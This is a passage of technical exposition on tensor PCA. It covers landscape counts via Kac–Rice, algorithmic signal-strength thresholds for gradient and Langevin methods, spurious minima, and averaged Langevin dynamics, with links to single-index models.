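The noise creates peaks and valleys in this flat region. *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* (Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues, 2017) counts them using the Kac–Rice formula. In one dimension, the formula counts the points where a function h crosses zero. Around each crossing, |h| is below a small number ε on an interval of length about 2ε/|h′|, so integrating |h′|/(2ε) over all points with |h| < ε adds 1 for each crossing. For stationary points in many dimensions, the gradient replaces h and the determinant of the Hessian replaces h′. Averaging over the noise then gives the expected number of stationary points.

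On the equator, the signal affects neither the gradient nor the Hessian if k is at least 3. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, the expected number is the product of

- the area of the sphere, (2πe/N)^(N/2);
- the probability density of a zero gradient, (N/(πk))^(N/2);
- the average absolute value of the Hessian's determinant, (k(k − 1)/(2e))^(N/2).

Most of this cancels, leaving (k − 1)^(N/2). For k = 3 and N = 100, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ stationary points. Setting k = 2 gives 1, which is consistent with the eigenvector problem having only 2N stationary points.

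Few of these points are local maxima. The expected number of local maxima on the equator grows exponentially with N, at a rate of ½log(k − 1) − (k − 2)/k, which is only 0.013 for k = 3. At N = 1,000, this gives about half a million local maxima among 10¹⁵⁰ stationary points. At N = 10,000, there are around 10⁵⁷ local maxima.

There are also good maxima, close to the signal. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues show that their overlap m is the larger solution of

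m^(2k−4)(1 − m²) = 1/(2kr²).

For k = 2, this becomes 1 − m² = 1/ρ², which gives the same overlap as before. For k = 3, there is no solution until r reaches 0.82, where the overlap jumps to 0.71, whereas in the matrix problem it grows continuously from zero. At a somewhat larger constant strength, the good maximum becomes the global one, so maximum likelihood succeeds if one can find that maximum. The bad maxima persist at every fixed r, in a band around the equator whose width shrinks like r^(−1/(k−2)).

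These are average counts, and rare samples with very many stationary points can dominate an average. *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (2018) calculates typical counts with a method from statistical physics. *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals* (2023) notes that the typical and average counts can have different growth rates in the spiked tensor model. At zero overlap, however, the 2018 calculation gave the same growth rate for both.

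### How strong the signal must be

A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N. To lie outside the band of bad maxima, it needs a signal strength r of order N^((k−2)/2). The tensor version of the power method has the same threshold. Other algorithms, such as spectral methods that rearrange the tensor into a matrix, need only N^((k−2)/4), and below that strength researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm works. With unlimited computation, a constant strength is enough. For N = 1,000,000 and without constants, the thresholds are:

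| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Best known polynomial-time algorithms | Constant | 32 | 1,000 |
| Plain gradient methods from a random start | Constant | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, prove that gradient descent and Langevin dynamics recover the signal above the last threshold. If r grows faster than N^((k−2)/2), both reach an overlap close to 1 within a time that does not depend on N. The theorem applies to random starts with a positive overlap, which are half of all starts.

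They argue that the flat equator, rather than the number of bad maxima, explains this threshold. Removing the noise g removes all the bad maxima, yet Langevin dynamics below the threshold still takes exponential time. The signal increases the overlap at a rate proportional to rmᵏ⁻¹, while the random steps reduce it at a rate proportional to m, because almost every direction leads back to the equator. Rescaling caused a similar loss in Oja's rule. For k = 2, both rates are proportional to m, so a constant r can be enough. For larger k, the overlap grows only if rmᵏ⁻² exceeds a constant, and at m = 1/√N this requires r to be of order N^((k−2)/2).

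Without random steps and without the noise g, gradient flow does find the signal, but slowly. The overlap then obeys

dm/dt = krmᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²),

which for small m has the same form as the equation for a deep linear network with k layers and small equal weights. Starting from 1/√N, the escape takes about N^((k−2)/2)/(k(k − 2)r), so the time is independent of N only if r is of order N^((k−2)/2).

Plain Langevin dynamics is conjectured to fail below the threshold from a uniformly random start when the noise g is present, but this has not been proved. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath prove that it fails for a different class of starts, whose distribution depends on the noise.

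### Success despite bad minima

A model that combines a matrix with a tensor separates the effect of bad minima from that of a flat equator. Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, observe a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor of order k that contain the same signal, and minimise the negative log-likelihood of both. Let s = ρ² measure the strength of the matrix signal, and let Δ be the noise variance of the tensor. The matrix gives the loss a negative curvature towards the signal at the equator, while the tensor adds exponentially many bad minima. (They call a minimum spurious if it is uncorrelated with the signal, whatever its loss.)

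They counted the minima with the Kac–Rice formula and followed gradient flow by numerically solving equations for the limit of large N. They also analysed approximate message passing, an iterative method similar to the power method but with a correction for its own previous step. For k = 3, the smallest values of s at which each succeeds are:

| Method or property | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector of the matrix alone | 1 | 1 |
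| Message passing on the combined loss | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow on the combined loss | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| No spurious minima left | 2.57 | 1.57 |

For Δ = 1 and s between 1.97 and 2.57, gradient flow finds the signal even though exponentially many spurious minima exist. As s falls, gradient flow slows down considerably even before these minima appear, and its convergence time grows without limit as s approaches 1.97.

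The table also shows that extra data can make gradient flow perform worse. At s = 1.5 and Δ = 1, the leading eigenvector of the matrix alone overlaps with the signal, but gradient flow on the combined loss does not find the signal. The tensor contains information about v, but near the equator it contributes mostly noise.

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explain the success with the BBP transition. At a stationary point on the equator, the Hessian is, up to a positive factor,

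W + tI − θvvᵀ, with θ = s/√(s + (k − 1)/Δ).

This is a spiked matrix with the sign of the signal reversed. The number t is larger at stationary points with lower loss. If θ is at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue is t − 2, so the points with t > 2 are minima. The flattest minima, with t close to 2, are also the most numerous, and gradient flow from a random start moves towards them.

When θ exceeds 1, the smallest eigenvalue becomes t − θ − 1/θ, and its eigenvector overlaps with the signal v. At t = 2 this eigenvalue is negative, so the flat minima become strict saddles with a descent direction towards v. Deeper minima remain. For example, at s = 2.3 and Δ = 1, every stationary point with t above about 2.011 is still a minimum. But gradient flow never gets to these minima, because it reaches the flat saddles first and leaves them towards the signal.

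The condition θ = 1 is equivalent to

s² = s + (k − 1)/Δ.

For k = 3, the solutions are s = 2 for Δ = 1 and s = 1.37 for Δ = 4, close to the numerical values of 1.97 and 1.35. The argument uses methods from statistical physics, and the formula was a conjecture when it was published. The argument's central assumption is that, in high dimensions, a random start almost never falls in the basin of a deeper minimum.

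### Averaging near the equator

Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) show in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* that gradient methods can do much better on tensors if one averages their positions. They run Langevin dynamics at such a high temperature that the position wanders almost freely over the sphere. The average of all positions overlaps noticeably with the signal, even though no single position does. Averaging cancels the random motion and leaves the small drift due to the gradient, averaged over the whole sphere.

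For k = 3, this average gradient is proportional to the vector whose j-th entry is the sum over i of the tensor entries with indices i, i and j. The signal contributes r·vⱼ, because the squares of the vᵢ add up to one. The noise contributes a vector with length of order √N, so the overlap of the average with v is about r/√N. With N = 1,000,000 and r = 32, this overlap is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random start. Starting from there, plain dynamics needs a signal strength of order 1/0.03, which is again about 32.

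Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, turn this idea into a complete method. They compute the average at high temperature, rescale it to the sphere and use it to start a second run at low temperature. For every k of at least 3, a version of this method recovers the signal in polynomial time once r is of order N^((k−2)/4), matching the best known algorithms. They prove the same for signals with entries of ±1, using a method that updates one entry at a time. The older threshold of N^((k−2)/2) is therefore not a limit on local methods in general. The conjecture about plain Langevin dynamics could still be true, because it concerns the current position rather than the average.

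The main difficulty in the proof is that both runs use the same noisy tensor, so the second run's starting point already depends on the noise. The guarantee also requires a very long first run. For k = 3, its length is about N⁴, or 10¹² for N = 1,000.

For even k, the average position contains no useful information, because x and −x have the same value of f. Wei and colleagues instead average xxᵀ and take its leading eigenvector, which reduces tensor PCA to an ordinary eigenvector problem. Das and Schramm use a similar matrix and suggest finding its leading eigenvector with a continuous version of Oja's rule during the first run, but they do not analyse that variant.

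The order of the tensor also has a counterpart in supervised learning, called the information exponent. Wei and colleagues consider single-index models, where the label is σ(vᵀx) plus noise for a known function σ, an unknown direction v and Gaussian inputs x. The information exponent of σ is the lowest positive order at which its Hermite expansion has a non-zero coefficient. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for t² in phase retrieval and 4 for t²exp(−t²).

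With an exponent of 1, the population loss has a slope at the equator. With an exponent of 2, the slope there is zero, but the loss still curves towards v, as in the eigenvector problem. With 3 or more, the slope and curvature are both zero. For an exponent k of at least 2, ordinary online stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ samples in d dimensions. Averaged Langevin dynamics, followed by a second stage when k is odd, needs only about d^(k/2). With d = 1,000 and k = 4, that reduces the number of samples from about a billion to about a million. Transforming the labels before training can sometimes lower the exponent itself.
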